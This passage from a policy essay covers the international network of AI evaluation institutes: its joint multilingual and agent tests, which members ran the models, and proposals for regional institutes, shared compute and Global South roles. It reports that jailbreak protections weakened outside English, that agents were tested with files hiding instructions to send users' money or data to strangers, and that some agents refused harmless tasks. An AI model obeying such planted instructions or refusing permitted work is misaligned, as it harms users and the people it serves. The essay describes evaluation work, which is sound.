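The members left five questions open: what to test first with limited money, how much to publish, how flexible a reporting template should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it, and whether an evaluation needs a "risk model". A risk model is a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to harm. Without one, institutes could agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether a government should worry.

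In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Much of the advice would help a new institute avoid embarrassing mistakes. For instance, before choosing a public test, evaluators should check whether leading models already get nearly everything right and whether the questions may have leaked into training data. They should also compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

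The guide does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also omits attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of what a model is inclined to do, and studies of how much a model helps a person. Nearly everything alarming in Britain's 2026 results came from these last four kinds of work. The network intends to address agents next.

### Testing together

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered safeguards in different languages, as well as cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested agents.

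*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language test. Singapore led it and chose two open-weight models to test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and produced versions in up to nine other languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. A third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its judgements.

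Safeguards usually worked slightly less well outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. Testers could easily have missed some failures without a speaker of the language. In Kiswahili, Malay and several others, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. The results come mostly from single runs and a few annotators per language, so they are more useful for designing the next test than for ranking languages.

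Agents did considerably worse, though the models and tasks were different. Singapore led the part of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) that covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models used simulated tools to work through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind contained an ordinary trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent had to publish.

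The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Failing a task did not always mean doing harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in the tasks with ordinary traps, if it could not work the tools. Such breakdowns occurred in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and a more skilful agent could score higher without being more careful.

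The finding about automatic marking matters more for small institutes. One of the two models acting as judges disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. The models were usually too lenient, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which hundreds of millions of people speak. A government that saved money by letting a model mark the tests would get its worst information in those languages.

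### Who ran the models

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public records of all three exercises to see what each institute had done. They distinguish authority over the design of a test from control of the computing, funding and model access the test needs; a country can have a good deal of either without any of the other.

| Member | Main documented work | Documented running of models |
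|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Helped lead all three exercises; wrote the annotation guides | Yes |
| Britain | Helped lead the pilot; led the agents' cybersecurity tests | Yes |
| United States | Helped lead the pilot; absent from the agent test | Yes, in the pilot |
| Australia | Checked English annotations; annotated Mandarin | Yes, in both later exercises |
| Japan | Provided test questions and annotated Japanese | Yes, in the language test |
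| France | Contributed tasks; tried a different prompt for the judge | Yes, in the agent test |
| South Korea | Tested different settings and sizes of model | Yes, in the agent test |
| EU | Took part through the AI Office | Yes, in the agent test |
| Canada | Annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi; helped analyse cybersecurity | None |
| Kenya | Annotated and analysed Kiswahili; wrote fraud tasks | None |

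The leading institutes ran the models in every exercise and built the tools for analysing the results. Sources differ on who led the language test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Britain, Japan and Singapore, whereas Vij and colleagues name only Singapore.

Kenya did more in the agent test than it had before. Its staff wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them, and they are among the report's authors. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and provided the scoring method. The public record does not show that Kenya has the right to run them again on next year's model.

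Canada is rich and was in much the same position, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that either country may have chosen its role, and that a report may describe the leader's work more fully than everyone else's. They also describe a Kenyan AI Safety Institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. By that description, Kenya would be the tenth jurisdiction outside the United States and China with a testing body, although it has no documented computing of its own.

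Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that only two gave the African team a high degree of independence. In Uganda, Sunbird AI studied speech recognition with a foundation grant and about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. A South African study of how well models recognise sentiment in African languages relied on university machines, some rented computing and volunteers. Independent testing on a narrow subject can therefore be cheap. African researchers had only partial independence when they designed the test but depended on someone else's computing or credits. This rating partly reflects the researchers' definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat a test.

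Their remedy is to let every participant lead some part of a joint test, including its scoring, and have direct access to the model. The terms should be in writing, last several years, and allow participants to publish separately and keep the tools they helped build. For Kenya, this could mean an account for the tested model, a modest computing budget and permission to reuse its own ten tasks, none of which would require Singapore to do less.

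### Dividing the work

Institutes can also specialise, so that none has to learn everything. The network tried this on a small scale with its open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what evaluators should publish, and France about priorities when resources are limited. The French institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test could change, and to begin with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

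Singapore and South Korea went further by jointly following up one finding of the agent test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they combined scenarios, tools and scoring methods that each had developed. They gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as helping a new employee get started, with no attacker trying to trick them. Singapore AISI reports that agents could finish a job correctly and still mishandle the data, so a company that checked only whether the work was done would have missed the problem.

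Specialisation is efficient as long as the partners stay on good terms. If Britain did all the cyber testing for ten countries and then lost access to a model, all ten would lose their information at once. Nobody else would be able to notice a British mistake either. The agent test shows why some duplication is useful. French testers who tried their own version noticed that the judge was being asked to work out what kind of task it was looking at, which the testers already knew. So even a country that leaves biology to Britain should probably keep one or two people who can repeat part of a British test.

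### A regional institute

Neighbouring countries could instead jointly fund one institute. The Atlantic Council argues that strengthening a region may be more valuable than setting up isolated national bodies. It envisions a federation of institutes that use compatible methods and reporting standards without central control, like the independent networks that make up the internet.

A regional institute could save its members considerable money. A lower-cost team of ten evaluators would need roughly $2.4 million a year, or $240,000 from each of ten countries. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could test models in Swahili without building the same test three times. The institute might also keep its staff more easily than a ministry, since an evaluator who wanted a change could move to another member country without leaving the institute.

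The EU's AI Office is the most developed regional body, but it relies on shared laws and a single market, which few other regions have. The Atlantic Council cites the Smart Africa AI Council as its African example but gives no instance of it testing a model. Governments setting up a new institute would have to agree on where to put it, which languages to test first and who pays when a member falls behind on its contributions. They would also need a way to act on its findings, because an institute in Nairobi could not order a Ugandan bank to stop using a model unless Uganda had given it that power.

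### Letting an international body act

Delegation is the most demanding option for governments, since they would have to accept decisions or test results that they did not control. A 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, cited in Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Their proposed roles range from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies.

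Natorski finds that, in practice, states still control the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation of mostly non-binding commitments, even in forums where companies and campaigners take part. Only a few states participate continuously in the most important forums.

States might delegate to a common testing site more readily than to a regulator. Developers would worry less about theft, because one secure site with staff from twenty countries would need only one copy of an unprotected model. Each government would have its own person on site, and a small state could contribute a specialist without building a secure facility. The developer and its home government would still have to agree, and a single American order could shut out every member at once.

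### A club that builds its own models

Middle powers would depend less on such permission if they had a frontier model of their own. ECFR wants the EU to start a club whose members would run joint research programmes, share their supercomputers and offer the results to poorer countries as an alternative to American and Chinese products. These programmes could become the basis of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states fund together.

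Europe would bring its planned AI gigafactories, a €20 billion programme for facilities with up to 100,000 advanced chips. Other members could use them in exchange for reasonable payment and access to their own machines. If the chips performed like Nvidia's H100, 100,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month, enough to reach California's definition of a frontier model. They would draw about 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of the Emirati campus's planned capacity. The club could therefore train a serious model but would struggle to keep up with developers that have several times as much hardware and replace it often.

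ECFR does not estimate the cost of the whole project. Anton Leicht's estimate for a group of democracies is $500 billion over four years, more than twenty times the gigafactory budget. ECFR hopes the project can cost less by pursuing other approaches, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world, where European and Japanese robotics companies could profit. But it also expects any successful approach to need large amounts of computing eventually, which makes large savings less likely.

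Members would have to resolve conflicts over money, who gets the chips when there aren't enough, who may download the finished model, and who can stop its release. They would also still buy most of the chips from American companies.

The project's effect on safety is uncertain. Its members would gain engineers who understand frontier training and a model that their evaluators could examine freely. But ECFR recommends leaving regulation for later, because Japan, India and most other middle powers care more about innovation. The club could then become another competitor at the frontier before its members had agreed on any limits, and their governments would be testing a product they had invested billions in. Oversight alone would need a much smaller pool of chips. One per cent of 100,000 chips would be more than enough to run most published tests on open-weight models.

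### The case for keeping the group small

A small group can start quickly. The network completed its three exercises in about eight months, far less than it takes to negotiate a treaty. Members had to agree on details such as which parts of a program to translate, and that would have been harder with eighty governments. However, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise by the network after July 2025, so having only ten members hasn't guaranteed a steady pace.

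Secrecy is a stronger argument for limiting membership, because every new member adds people and computers that a spy could target. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, except about data on biological, chemical and cyber weapons and details of jailbreaks.

Competence also matters, because one careless participant can spoil a joint result. In the agent test, inconsistent translations sometimes made the simulated tools fail, so the analysts couldn't tell how the agent would have behaved. But a smaller group would not have solved that problem. Telugu and Hindi were among the languages where automatic judges did worst, and the network had no Indian institute to help.

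### Are the others only bystanders?

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenged the assumption that countries of the Global South can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They gave technical reasons, about where people build and adapt models, and a strategic one, about how these countries have shaped other international rules. In the three years since, some of the paper's claims have held up better than others.

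| Claim in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Countries such as India could train advanced AI on their own supercomputers | Weaker. India had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, but South Asia had only two public AI supercomputers in Stanford's count for 2025 |
| Companies could train models in data centres there | Stronger for the Gulf, where American companies are partners in a five-gigawatt campus |
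| People there could make open models dangerous by altering them | Stronger. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks |
| Developers need human feedback from workers there | Probably weaker. Developers also train models on mathematics and code that software can mark |
| These countries can shape global rules | Stronger in numbers. More than 140 states co-sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity-building, but it binds nobody |

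The paper includes Singapore in the Global South, which is hard to justify by income today, and the Gulf states are also rich. The poorest countries are still unlikely places to train a frontier model, but anyone there with some rented chips can now adapt a capable one.

A country with weak laws but no large data centres can't undermine a limit on frontier training, and most of the hardware is in a handful of places. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's warning that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology", which Abungu and colleagues quote in their opening, is therefore too strong for training. If such a limit covered only the United States and China, developers trying to escape it would most likely move to a rich state with plenty of electricity and a friendly government. Such a state belongs in the agreement even if it has never tested a model.

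The warning is much more accurate for misuse. A fraud gang can run an altered open-weight model from any country where the police won't look for it, and its victims may live anywhere, so a club of ten states leaves too many gaps. China's absence is probably the largest, because its developers publish many of the best open-weight models.

The strategic argument for including developing countries in the testing is that excluding them would make it harder to persuade them that a restriction made by others is about safety and not about protecting somebody's lead. Abungu and colleagues recall that many developing countries regarded the move away from fossil fuels as a threat to their growth, and that this affected climate negotiations. In disputes over patents, developing countries insisted that public health came first. They could similarly conclude that highly capable AI is essential to their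 development and resist anything that might slow it. The emphasis on access at the New Delhi summit suggests that many governments are already inclined to this view.

A simpler argument concerns legitimacy. A government whose hospitals or banks could suffer from a failed model has a reasonable claim to a say in how others test that model, even if the government lacks good engineers. This doesn't entitle every government to a copy of the model or to instructions for attacking it. Most of the dispute becomes easier to resolve once a say in testing is separated from access to these materials.

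### Different roles for different states

The World Internet Conference proposes that the responsibilities of governments, companies and the public should depend on their actual control over models and their uses, their access to information and their ability to respond. For states, this principle suggests a different membership for each job.

| Job | Who takes part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Every state that names a contact point | Any state can be a victim |
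| Test methods and non-sensitive results | Every state | Sharing them costs little |
| Joint tests of released models | States with trained staff, each leading some part | They bring languages and local knowledge |
| Dangerous tests and unreleased models | A few secure sites, with vetted staff from many states | Leaks could do serious harm |
| Limits on training | First the states with developers, chip factories or large data centres | They can enforce or evade the limit |

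This would preserve most of the advantages of a small group where they matter and let in many more states elsewhere. It would also create a new risk that the states in the inner group would never judge others ready to join. Published entry requirements, a review every few years, and a right for the other states to choose some of the tests would help. Kenya, for example, might ask the secure sites to test whether an unreleased model can defraud users of mobile money, and receive an answer without seeing the method.

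Members of the inner group would have to give something up, and they may see no reason to do so before a crisis. The September Call for Control came only after agents had broken into real systems. Chatham House describes it as just a call to action, though perhaps a promising sign that middle powers are creating the means to coordinate. In an October speech at Chatham House, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI together.

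A serious attack would probably lead to a decision within days, but secure test sites, vetted staff and reliable tests in Hindi take months or years to prepare. The ten institutes have at least learned whom to contact and which parts of a program to leave in English.
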